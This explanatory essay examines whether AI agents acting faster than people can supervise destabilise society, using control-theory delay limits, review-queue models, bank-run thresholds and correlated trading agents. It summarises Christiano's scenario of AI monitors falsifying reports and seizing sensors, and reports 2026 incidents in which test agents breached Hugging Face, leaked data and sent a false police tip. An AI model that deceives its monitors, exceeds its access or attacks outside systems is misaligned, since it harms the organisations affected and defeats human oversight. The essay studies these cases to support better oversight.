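# Social stability when AI agents act faster than people can understand or supervise

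## The argument and its terms

AI agents are AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps, with little or no human input at each one. They trade, write software and negotiate with other agents, in some settings faster and in greater numbers than any person can follow. Some people argue that a society run this way would be unstable, because an error could spread through many systems before anyone noticed and corrected it. Critics reply that fast machines can also catch errors fast. Others worry about the opposite outcome, an automated order so stable that nobody could change it. The dispute draws on control theory, the study of financial crashes, military planning and research on AI safety.

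*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night on which AI agents added eleven features to an iPhone note-taking app. One agent acted as manager and wrote no code. For each feature, it started a new agent, approved that agent's plan and let it build. Two more agents, one running on Anthropic's Claude and one on OpenAI's GPT, reviewed the change, and the agent that built it fixed the problems they found. The manager then merged the result into the app's code and started on the next feature. The run lasted 14.6 hours, and no step in the routine requires a person.

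When agents propose, check and approve one another's work in a notes app, little can go badly wrong. The same arrangement could also run a warehouse or a payment system, and the argument about stability concerns a society that relies on it widely.

*Stability* is a society's tendency to return to working order after a shock, with its basic institutions intact. The term is neutral, so a dictatorship that recovers from every uprising counts as stable.

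*Oversight* is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it, and change or stop it in time. Blahunka had a transcript of everything the agents did that night and could review it afterwards, though another agent did the reading. Under the routine, nobody was responsible for stopping a bad change before the manager merged it.

*Slack* is time, money, capacity or skill held beyond what normal operation needs, so that a firm or a society can absorb a shock. For example, a day between the merge and users receiving the new version is slack.

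Six more terms recur in the debate.

| Term | Meaning | Example from software work |
|---|---|---|
| Response lag | The time from the start of a problem to the moment a correction takes effect | An agent merges a faulty change at 2 a.m. and a developer undoes it at 9 a.m.: seven hours |
| Human check | A point at which an action cannot proceed, or cannot stand, without a person's informed decision | A developer must read and approve a change before release |
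| Tight coupling | A condition in which one part's failure reaches other parts quickly, with no buffer between them | Thousands of apps automatically load the newest version of a shared component |
| Cascade | A chain of events in which each failure or reaction triggers further ones | The component crashes one service, and the services that depend on it crash in turn |
| Circuit breaker | A rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold | Releases stop when more than 1% of requests fail |
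| Verification cost | What it costs a person or firm to establish that an agent's work is correct and safe | The hours an expert spends testing a change |

### Speed, volume and comprehension

People who fear losing track of AI agents often treat three separate problems as one. A speed gap exists when agents act before a person can react. A volume gap exists when agents take more actions than the available people can examine. A comprehension gap exists when a single action is too complex for a person to judge, even with plenty of time.

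Suppose a wholesaler lets its AI purchasing agents negotiate with suppliers' agents. The agents settle each contract in two seconds and produce 2,000 a day. The owner rules that no contract binds the firm until 24 hours after the agents agree to it. This closes the speed gap by giving people a day to object. But a buyer who needs ten minutes per contract can read only 48 in an eight-hour day, so reading all 2,000 would take 42 buyers. The owner therefore caps the agents at 48 contracts a day, and one buyer reads them all.

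If each price also depended on a forecast of the electricity market and on discounts the agents had promised across thirty other contracts, the buyer could read every page in time and still be unable to tell a good deal from a bad one. Conversely, if the agents placed only one-line orders for boxes of paper, anyone could judge an order at a glance, but 2,000 of them could still go out before anyone looked.

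*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the gaps are distinct. It describes control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, repeated until the goal is reached. Too little reaction time makes the intervention late. Too many small disturbances at once overwhelm the whole loop, which the paper lists as a separate kind of failure. A comprehension gap affects the deciding step, as when the buyer sees the contract and has the power to reject it but has no basis for deciding. None of this requires a hostile or superintelligent machine. On the paper's account, people can lose control simply because AI has disrupted their surroundings, even if no AI has gained control.

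Blahunka's night fits none of the three gaps well. Eleven features in 14.6 hours is one every 80 minutes, and the model was working for only 26% of that time, so a person could have kept up. The routine had no human check because its designer left it out. Some loss of oversight is therefore a choice, and competition can push people towards that choice.

The volume gap is clear at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

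### The argument from speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki page that Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, sets out the best-known general version. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.) It has four premises:

1. Advancing AI may tend to produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
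2. Faster change reduces people's ability to control what happens, because people need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. A future that people do not keep choosing for themselves will probably turn out badly by their own standards.

Grace and her co-authors compare this to driving. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it travels before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. The paper uses "control" to mean the ordinary habits that keep things safe, such as noticing a problem when it appears, dealing with it while it is small, and understanding a situation before choosing a response.

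The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the third. It is hard to deny that faster change reduces control, at least if people's tools for responding stay the same. But control becomes negligible only if the pace keeps rising past what people can handle and nobody slows it down. The argument doesn't explain why people would let that happen, so it needs a reason from elsewhere, usually competition.

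A good deal also depends on what "speed" means. AI Impacts distinguishes four senses, and they belong to two different subjects.

| What becomes faster | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI systems act much faster than the human activity they replace | Running agents |
| New AI systems arrive faster than earlier technologies of similar impact | The pace of technological change |
| AI produces other new technologies, such as weapons, faster than people did before | The pace of technological change |
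| Technological change alters society faster than it used to | The pace of technological change |

Slowing AI agents and slowing AI development require different remedies. A five-minute trading halt slows agents that are already running but doesn't delay the next model, while a year's pause in developing new models wouldn't slow today's agents. The two problems are still connected, because when new systems arrive every few months, what people learned about the old ones goes out of date, and so do the safeguards they built on that knowledge. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who raised a related worry in 2021 that if highly capable agents soon follow the first serious warning incidents, researchers and policymakers will have little time to learn from those incidents.

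AI Impacts also lists five counterarguments, whose strength depends on whether the concern is the pace of technological change or the speed of running agents. One is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. That is a fair doubt about the pace of change, but it doesn't apply to running agents, whose speed anyone can measure. Another is that a prediction of humanity's destruction, an extremely rare event, should face a high burden of proof. A claim about instability faces a lower one, since financial crashes, blackouts and failed states are fairly common. A third objection, also correct, is that the argument would support alarm about a wide range of technologies and gives little help in identifying the dangerous ones. Answering it requires naming particular mechanisms and testing them. For anyone worried about running agents, the most serious of the five is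 that AI will speed up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers themselves. Its strength depends on how well automatic safeguards work.

### Whether human steering has mattered

The remaining objection disputes the premise that the future will turn out badly unless people keep choosing its course. Perhaps civilisation never survived by deliberate steering. AI Impacts states this doubt in one line, without arguing for it, but one can make a case. European societies came through the Black Death in the fourteenth century without knowing its cause and without any authority able to direct a response. Nobody designed the price system or the common law as a whole, and both have outlived many of the governments that tried to manage them.

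Chin and colleagues cite more radical views. One is that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Another, from the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, is that an outsider can only "perturb" a political system and never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that shaping a system's conditions and incentives already counts as control, though an imperfect kind, and that control comes in levels, so a person may lose it over details and keep it over larger goals.

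There are also clear cases of deliberate steering. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Markets and customs would not have done that on their own. Reaching the agreement took thirteen years, which is quick for a treaty but very slow compared with the speed at which AI agents act.

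Neither set of examples settles the matter, because "steering" covers two things. One is central direction, where somebody understands a danger to the whole society and acts on it. The other is the many small corrections people make in the course of their work, such as when a clerk queries an odd payment or a farmer sees that the seed has failed and plants something else. The Black Death is evidence that a society can survive without much central direction, but the survivors never stopped making small corrections, so it isn't evidence that a society can survive without them.

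So the objection seriously weakens the broad form of the premise, and those who say civilisation needs someone to steer it have the burden of showing that it does. The instability argument needs only the narrower claim that people in ordinary jobs catch errors that nothing else catches. If agents take over those jobs, the long record of societies muddling through is no longer a guide, because people did that work in the past. Agents might do it as well or better, but there is no historical case to show whether they would.

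### A well-run world that nobody understands

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), gave an early and unusually full account of how such a society might go wrong. His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is set in a world that handles AI rather well.

At the start, AI systems run factories and shipping, choose investments, and design drones and further AI systems, and people can still follow what they do. As the boom accelerates, nobody can explain why one factory design beats another, so people judge by results, such as a rising balance in an investment account or cities that stay safe in elaborate war games. Then there are scandals in which an AI adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy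 take a city and corrupt the communications so that all looks well.

People fix these problems by penalising any fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors, and adding cameras and satellites until a single corrupted source can no longer hide trouble. When drones threaten the cities with theft and extortion, new rules make attacks traceable and the cities become safe again, although nobody quite understands the rules or the surveillance behind them. For a while people can still shut the whole system down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Meanwhile, people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

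People gradually lose the ability to tell a real warning from a false one. They train AI watchdogs to look for danger, and the watchdogs always find some. Sceptical AI auditors insist that there is a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would follow. When investigators take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of components whose purpose they cannot work out. Meanwhile, the machines have learned to make sure that no trouble ever appears in the reports. Eventually the surest way to do that is to seize the sensors and the data and stop anyone who would interfere, so the reports are still excellent when people are dead or powerless.

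The main failure is of comprehension, though speed plays a part because people's understanding improves too slowly to keep up. The society is stable for nearly the whole story. It absorbs every shock, but each recovery leaves it more dependent on machinery that nobody can inspect. Measuring stability alone would have shown no problem until the last chapter.

Christiano wrote that his story makes alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and placed it at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The story assumes that the world goes from somewhat strange to unrecognisable in about three years, but he guessed that this could take anywhere from three to thirty. He thought a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubted that society would be so competent, and saw a likely family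 of stories in which AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere much earlier, and the mechanisms for correcting them break down as civilisation collapses. He chose not to write that version, which is much closer to the instability argument.

Lack of understanding is also not enough to cause the disaster. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) said that he does not understand how an Amazon warehouse works either, and that a world only AI systems understand is not inherently bad. He expected AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems in good futures as well as bad ones. The story ends badly because the monitors prioritize clean reports over people's safety. Even without that problem, society would have to trust its AI systems with no independent way to check whether it should.

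### Agents at work in 2026

Christiano was writing about a possible future. Four years later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described part of it as already happening. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) says that the adoption of agents is creating an economic layer in which agents deal with one another "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". It sorts such economies by whether somebody planned them and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy outside. It argues that the world is drifting into a vast agent economy that is unplanned and highly permeable. No firm or government can prevent this alone, because permeability results from everybody's choices together.

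In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people's agents try to book the same holiday room for the same date. Both negotiate with a third agent that handles the booking, one of them gives way, and the other pays it compensation in a currency that only agents use. The agent that gave way can later spend the money on something its owner cares about more. Tomašev and colleagues think such bargaining could become constant and extremely fast, and they want safeguards in place beforehand because people will often be unable to supervise it as it happens.

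They are more cautious in their introduction than in their abstract, writing that current trends "could potentially lead" to an economy of this kind. Figures from late 2026 allow a partial check.

The argument starts with how long AI agents can work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the best model METR had measured by January could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, and that its successor had reached roughly twelve hours by early March. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can complete tasks that would take a person about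 a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual models' scores. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever assumptions were used, but that one plausible error in the human timings could shift a model's score by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

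A week-long task in this sense is one that would take a *person* a week, which doesn't mean that anyone leaves an agent alone for a week. The evidence on how long agents are actually left to run is anecdotal. Besides Blahunka's 14.6 hours, *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, 2026) records a single prompt that set off 23 hours of work, much of it by 22 long-lived helper agents. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) relays a developer's method for extending such runs further, in which each agent briefs a new one and stops before its own working memory fills up. *Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, 2026) is a guide to making agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves how and when to act.

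Counting agents is harder. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) catalogued 30 leading systems and noted that developers document the field inconsistently. The best figures come from inside one firm, Anthropic, which is an extreme case. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents' working hours there overtook employees' in March 2026. Wilmers and colleagues counted six hours of interactive agent work for every hour of human work by August. People were still involved in the process, and agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input.

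All this supports Tomašev and colleagues on software and office work. There is much less evidence on agents that buy from and sell to each other. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a summary of a blog post, lists nine always-on products launched or updated during the year and notes that some can spend money. The capability therefore exists, but the summary doesn't show how much people use it.

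*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Running around the clock, the agents on the most capable models alone would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. These are estimates of capacity, and Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough work to fill it.

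## Why late or overloaded supervision fails to correct errors

A correction that would work if made immediately can make matters worse if it arrives late, because the situation has changed in the meantime. Engineers have long studied this problem in heating systems and autopilots, and control theory gives exact limits on how late a correction can be. These limits apply more loosely to people who supervise AI agents. Their corrections may be late because nobody noticed the problem sooner, or because it was waiting behind other things they had to check.

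### Correction with a delay

Suppose a wholesaler's AI purchasing agents buy 100 pallets more than the warehouse needs. A manager cuts orders to reduce the surplus, and cuts them more when the surplus is larger. If her figures are up to date, the cuts shrink with the surplus and the stock settles at its target. But if her figures are an hour old, her screen still shows a surplus when the real one has reached zero, so she keeps cutting and the warehouse runs short. She then raises orders, and the same delay makes her order too much.

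In symbols, let x(t) be the surplus at time t, with a shortage counting as negative. Let τ (tau) be the response lag and k the strength of the correction, meaning the share of the reported surplus that she removes per hour. Then

x′(t) = −k·x(t−τ)

where x′(t) is the rate at which the surplus changes. The stock settles only if k times τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57.

If k is 1 per hour and the lag is one hour, kτ is 1 and the stock settles. The surplus stays at 100 for the first hour, falls to zero by the end of the second and becomes a shortage of 50 by the end of the third. The next swings are a surplus of 24 and a shortage of 11. With the same k and a lag of two hours, kτ is 2, and the surplus of 100 turns into a shortage of 150, then a surplus of 208, then a shortage of 287. The manager applies the same rule correctly in both cases. If she can't get fresher figures, she can halve the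 strength of her corrections, which brings kτ back to 1, but the stock then takes twice as long to settle as it did with the one-hour lag.

Exactly at the limit, the stock keeps swinging by the same amount forever, and the lag is a quarter of a cycle, so the manager makes her deepest cuts when the surplus is already zero. Bernard (2009) notes in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* that corrective feedback, which is common in biology and physics, tends to produce such oscillations.

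People make this mistake too. In the beer game, a classroom exercise that MIT developed around 1960, each player runs one stage of a supply chain in which deliveries take weeks. Customer demand rises once and then stays level. Players typically forget the goods already on their way, so they order far too much and later cut their orders almost to nothing.

### Problems that grow by themselves

The surplus pallets at least sat still while the manager waited for her figures. Some errors grow. Suppose the purchasing agents treat one another's bids as evidence of what goods are worth, so that a mistaken price drags other prices further from the right level and the gap doubles every ten minutes. If x is now the gap and a is its rate of growth, then

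x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

Doubling every ten minutes makes a equal to the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 10, about 0.069 per minute. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the lag at which correction stops working. In this notation it is

τ* = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

The correction strength k must exceed the error's growth rate a, because otherwise the error outgrows the correction even with no delay. As a approaches zero, the formula reduces to π/(2k), the same limit as in the warehouse case.

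Kunisch and Rodrigues also prove that τ* is always less than 1/a, however strong the correction is. So proportional correction can work only if aτ is below 1. For the price error, the lag must be less than 14.4 minutes, and in practice the limit is tighter.

| Strength of correction (k) relative to growth (a) | Longest lag that still works |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 13.5 minutes |
| 1.5 times | 10.9 minutes |
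| 2 times | 8.7 minutes |
| 5 times | 4.0 minutes |
| 10 times | 2.1 minutes |

When supervisors act on old information, a stronger response to a fast-growing problem overshoots at shorter delays. A weaker response tolerates more delay but corrects the problem more slowly. A correction at 1.1 times the growth rate would take 100 minutes to halve the gap, even with no delay.

The limit of 1/a is the time in which an unchecked problem grows to about 2.7 times its original size. Supervisors who respond in proportion to the problem must act before then. Because the limit depends on how fast the problem grows, a long lag can be acceptable when growth is slow. If a problem takes ten years to double, the limit is 14.4 years, so thirteen years of diplomacy, like those before the Montreal Protocol, could still be in time.

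All this assumes that the supervisor only reacts to the latest report. Kunisch and Rodrigues propose a better method, which acts on a forecast. It takes the best current estimate of the state, adds the effect of corrections already on their way, and calculates what the state will be when a new correction arrives. The warehouse manager would do much the same if she counted the orders she had already cancelled. *Effects of Roots of Maximal Multiplicity on the Stability* (2020) describes a method that combines two delayed measurements, both of which also reflect the correction currently in force. In the system it analyses, this works for lags up to 2/a, or about 29 minutes at the growth rate of the price error.

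Better information therefore gives supervisors more time to act. But a forecast is only as good as the forecaster's understanding of how the problem develops. People who cannot follow what their agents are doing will forecast badly, which makes it harder for them to make up for being slower than the agents.

Real reports also vary in age, but this variation need not make a system unstable. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) proves that if a system is stable with one fixed lag, it is also stable when the correction combines information of different ages with the same average. The proof assumes that the mix of ages stays the same over time. That assumption fails when supervisors fall behind, because the average age rises.

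### How a backlog forms

Suppose one reviewer can check 30 items an hour, at an average of two minutes each. Items arrive at random, and she takes them in order. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both quantities measured in items per hour.

| Items arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time until the review is finished |
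|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |
| 31 | Over 100% | Rises without limit |

Items wait because they arrive in clusters and some take longer to check than others. The reviewer can't use quiet minutes to check items that haven't arrived yet. If an item arrived exactly every two minutes and took exactly two minutes to check, no item would wait.

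If a reviewer can check 30 items an hour and 31 arrive, the backlog grows by an average of one item an hour. After a working year of 2,000 hours, about 2,000 items are waiting, and a new one waits about 67 working hours for review. A reviewer just below capacity recovers very slowly from a surge. If 60 extra items arrive at once, a reviewer who normally gets 15 an hour clears them in four hours, while one who normally gets 29 needs 60 hours.

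Waiting time is part of the response lag, so a queue can delay a correction past the limit long before the reviewer is overloaded. Suppose reports of the price error go through this reviewer and her queue is the only source of delay. If 26 items arrive an hour, the average time to a finished review is 15 minutes, which exceeds the 14.4-minute limit. She would fail to contain the error even though she is idle for 13% of the day. The delay gets worse if errors generate alerts, because the queue is then longest when the error is growing.

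Supervisors can put urgent items first only if someone or something can recognise them without a full review. Anthropic used machines for this in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At 30 transcripts an hour per person, reviewing the 9.2 million would have taken about 150 people a year, and reviewing the full set would have taken about 8,000. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious.

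Anthropic had reason to search so broadly. An AI agent had run an earlier search, which identified about 141,000 transcripts to examine but missed a relevant set containing an incident from January. This kind of sorting reduces reviewers' workload, but the items it misses never reach the review queue, so a short backlog is not evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Where the time goes

Response lag has four parts. *Detection* is the time until a person or an automatic monitor notices that something is wrong. *Diagnosis* is the time people then need to work out what is happening and why, *decision* is the time until someone with the authority to act chooses a response, and *effect* is the time the response takes to work. Shortening one part helps little if another takes most of the time. In the incidents of 2026, detection was usually the longest part.

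The best-documented case is from July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the intrusion involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, which is about 290 an hour, or one every twelve seconds. One person could not have kept up, but ten reviewers on duty at all times, each checking 30 actions an hour, would have been just enough.

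OpenAI had automatic monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they were not running on these tests. The intrusion began on 11 July, and OpenAI received its first security alert eight days later. The agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

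Diagnosis took another day and depended on a coincidence, though OpenAI and Hugging Face had each held half of the explanation for days. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face login credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. According to Willison, OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same event.

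OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, before it knew about the connection to Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion itself. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from an AI model. OpenAI, which was running the agents, took eight days to notice anything, compared with the two or three days Hugging Face needed to deal with the attack.

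The eight-day figure also understates the delay, because it counts from the start of the intrusion. An OpenAI team had seen unauthorised activity by an agent in late May, about six weeks earlier. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant that earlier activity was. OpenAI had in one sense detected the problem in May, but the team that saw it was not the one that could have acted on it.

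OpenAI has since required staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This limits the combined time for diagnosis and decision, because staff don't have to understand a problem before stopping it. At the pace of the July intrusion, agents would take about 150 actions in those 30 minutes. The rule does not improve detection, for which OpenAI is relying on wider monitoring. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this test favors the monitors because OpenAI has improved them since studying the incident.

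Anthropic's cases took longer to come to light. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July one of the company's models, while carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The January incident that the first search missed came to light in August, about seven months later.

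The affected organisations often didn't notice either. When Anthropic contacted those affected by its first three cybersecurity incidents, two said they had not detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) lists further cases, including an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June, which became public later. However, the date of an announcement is a poor guide to how quickly an organisation responded, because it may have fixed the problem well before announcing it.

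These cases show that lags of a week or more occurred at two of the leading AI companies, in tests the companies were running themselves. The average of these figures is not a reliable estimate of the typical lag. Companies seldom publish errors they catch within minutes, so the public record looks slower than everyday practice. The record also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which may have the longest lags.

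### Where the models mislead

The false tip did almost no damage, even though the lag was 81 days and the limit was 14 minutes. The police site had marked it as spam, and it never reached a detective. It didn't multiply in the meantime, so the delay did little harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and similar cases, describes their real-world impact as minimal. Many errors, such as a wrong invoice, don't grow with time, so the formula for growing problems doesn't apply to them.

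Errors that do grow eventually reach a limit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had coordinated. In Forlini's account of their findings, hundreds of agents were taking part within hours of one agent's discovery. To take a hypothetical but plausible figure, if one agent became 256 in eight hours, the number doubled every hour and the limit on the lag would have been about 87 minutes. But the investigators counted only 1,200 agents in contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Once growth levels off, the damage depends mainly on how much the agents can access and for how long.

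The formulas are also too optimistic because they treat every error as reversible. The manager can always send pallets back. But during the July incident, some of OpenAI's agents copied private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could cancel login credentials, but it could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read the data. When harm is irreversible, the size of the worst error matters more than whether the system eventually settles. A system that passes the kτ test can still swing far enough to ruin somebody before it settles.

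The queue model counts every finished review as a good one. A reviewer with 60 items waiting can clear them in a minute by approving them all. The average wait is then short, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reviews.

Besides pushing back in proportion to the latest report, supervisors can halt an activity, which stops the growth while they work out what happened, or install automatic corrections that act within seconds. They can also set limits before anything goes wrong. If the wholesaler's agents can't spend more than $10,000 a day without approval, an error that goes unnoticed for eight days costs at most $80,000, whether the agents make ten purchases a day or ten thousand. The owner doesn't need a forecast or quick reactions, but does need to have guessed correctly what to limit. A spending cap would not have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the tip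 cost nothing to send.

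## How fast agents with similar reactions turn a shock into a run

Some problems grow because each reaction gives others a reason to react in the same way. A bank run is the standard example. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and puts the rest into loans and bonds, which it can't sell quickly at full price. It can pay a few depositors from its cash, but if many withdraw, it has to sell assets at a loss, and the last in the queue may not get all their money back. So even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound has good reason to withdraw if they expect others to.

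In March 2023, people and companies with deposits at Silicon Valley Bank in California asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, as Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) recount in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. AI agents managing the same money might withdraw it faster, and they might all reach the same decision at once.

### A threshold for runs

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model a large number of investors, some human and some AI, who each decide after a shock whether to run or stay. The financial system's resilience, θ (theta), is the share of investors it can lose before it fails. If θ is 0.3, a crisis occurs once 30% have run.

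An investor who runs gains and loses nothing. An investor who stays pays c, such as the cost of financing a position, and receives b if there is no crisis. If c is 4 and b is 10, she gains 6 if the system survives and loses 4 if it fails. Staying is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of survival is above c/b, which is 40% here.

Nobody knows θ exactly, so each investor relies on a private estimate and runs if it falls below some cutoff. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether most other estimates are higher or lower than hers. As far as she knows, the share of investors who will run is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%, so the chance that fewer than 40% run is 40%. If everyone who runs gets out, the chance that the system survives is therefore θ. She is indifferent between running and staying, so this chance must equal c/b. If c/b is 0.4,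 only systems with resilience below 0.4 suffer a run.

Speed changes the result. Suppose an AI investor who runs always gets out, but a human gets out in time only with probability p. A human who fails is no worse off than if she had stayed, so she has the same reason to try as before. But less money leaves. If AI investors make up a share μ (mu) of the total and everyone runs, the share that gets out is (1−μ)p + μ. The investor at the cutoff now expects the outflow to be anywhere between zero and that maximum, so the chance of survival is θ divided by the maximum. Setting this equal to c/b gives the critical resilience:

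θ* = (c/b)[(1−μ)p + μ]

With c/b at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the threshold doubles as AI replaces human investors.

| AI share of investors (μ) | Share that gets out if everyone runs | Critical resilience (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.40 |

A higher threshold means that stronger systems can fail. A system with a resilience of 0.25 survives when all the investors are human, because each knows that many of the others would be too slow to get out. When half the investors are AI, the threshold is 0.30 and the same system suffers a run, although its finances have not changed. A system with a resilience of 0.35 becomes vulnerable when more than three quarters of the investors are AI.

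In this formula, an AI investor differs from a human only in getting out reliably, not in intelligence, so a good banking app could have the same effect. AI adds little where people are already quick. If p is 0.9, it raises the threshold only from 0.36 to 0.40.

The model doesn't represent time either, because every investor chooses just once. Danielsson and Uthemann predict that crises which used to take days or weeks could happen in minutes or hours. That is plausible, but it follows from how fast AI can trade, not from the model.

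### Better information and shared information

AI may also give investors more accurate estimates of θ. In the model, this doesn't move the threshold, but it makes investors behave more alike near it. When estimates are rough, some investors leave a sound system and others stay in a doomed one. As estimates become precise, nearly everyone stays if resilience is just above the threshold and runs if it is just below. If half the investors are AI, a fall in resilience from 0.31 to 0.29 could turn almost no withdrawals into a complete run. A regulator who relied on a gradual rise in withdrawals as a warning would have very little time to act.

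Shared information is a bigger problem for the argument for a single threshold, because that argument depends on investors being unsure what others have seen. If they all rely mainly on the same public signal, each can guess what the rest will do. The same system could then end up with everyone staying because they expect others to stay, or everyone running because they expect a run. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this situation more likely, since firms use similar models and buy data from the same few suppliers. A small piece of coordinated misinformation could then be enough to start a run.

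They also find that AI can stabilise markets. Above the threshold, more accurate estimates mean that fewer investors leave without good reason, and AI traders can absorb minor shocks. Danielsson and Uthemann expect markets to be calmer from day to day but extreme events to be worse, partly because each financial crisis differs from earlier ones, so AI trained on past data is least reliable when the decision matters most. The outcome also depends on how well the authorities prepare, including whether they have their own AI tools.

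The theory is hard to test in quiet times because people who think AI makes markets safer and people who think it makes them fragile both predict long periods of calm.

### Whether AI agents react alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and recorded what each one bought or sold. They then removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value explained, and compared what was left. If these leftovers have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ (rho) between agents, the variance of the average across N agents is

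(1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

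Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike. After they controlled for capability, two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies. If that holds generally, buying from several suppliers would do little to restore diversity. But the finding rests on 21 pairs from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could affect the result a good deal.

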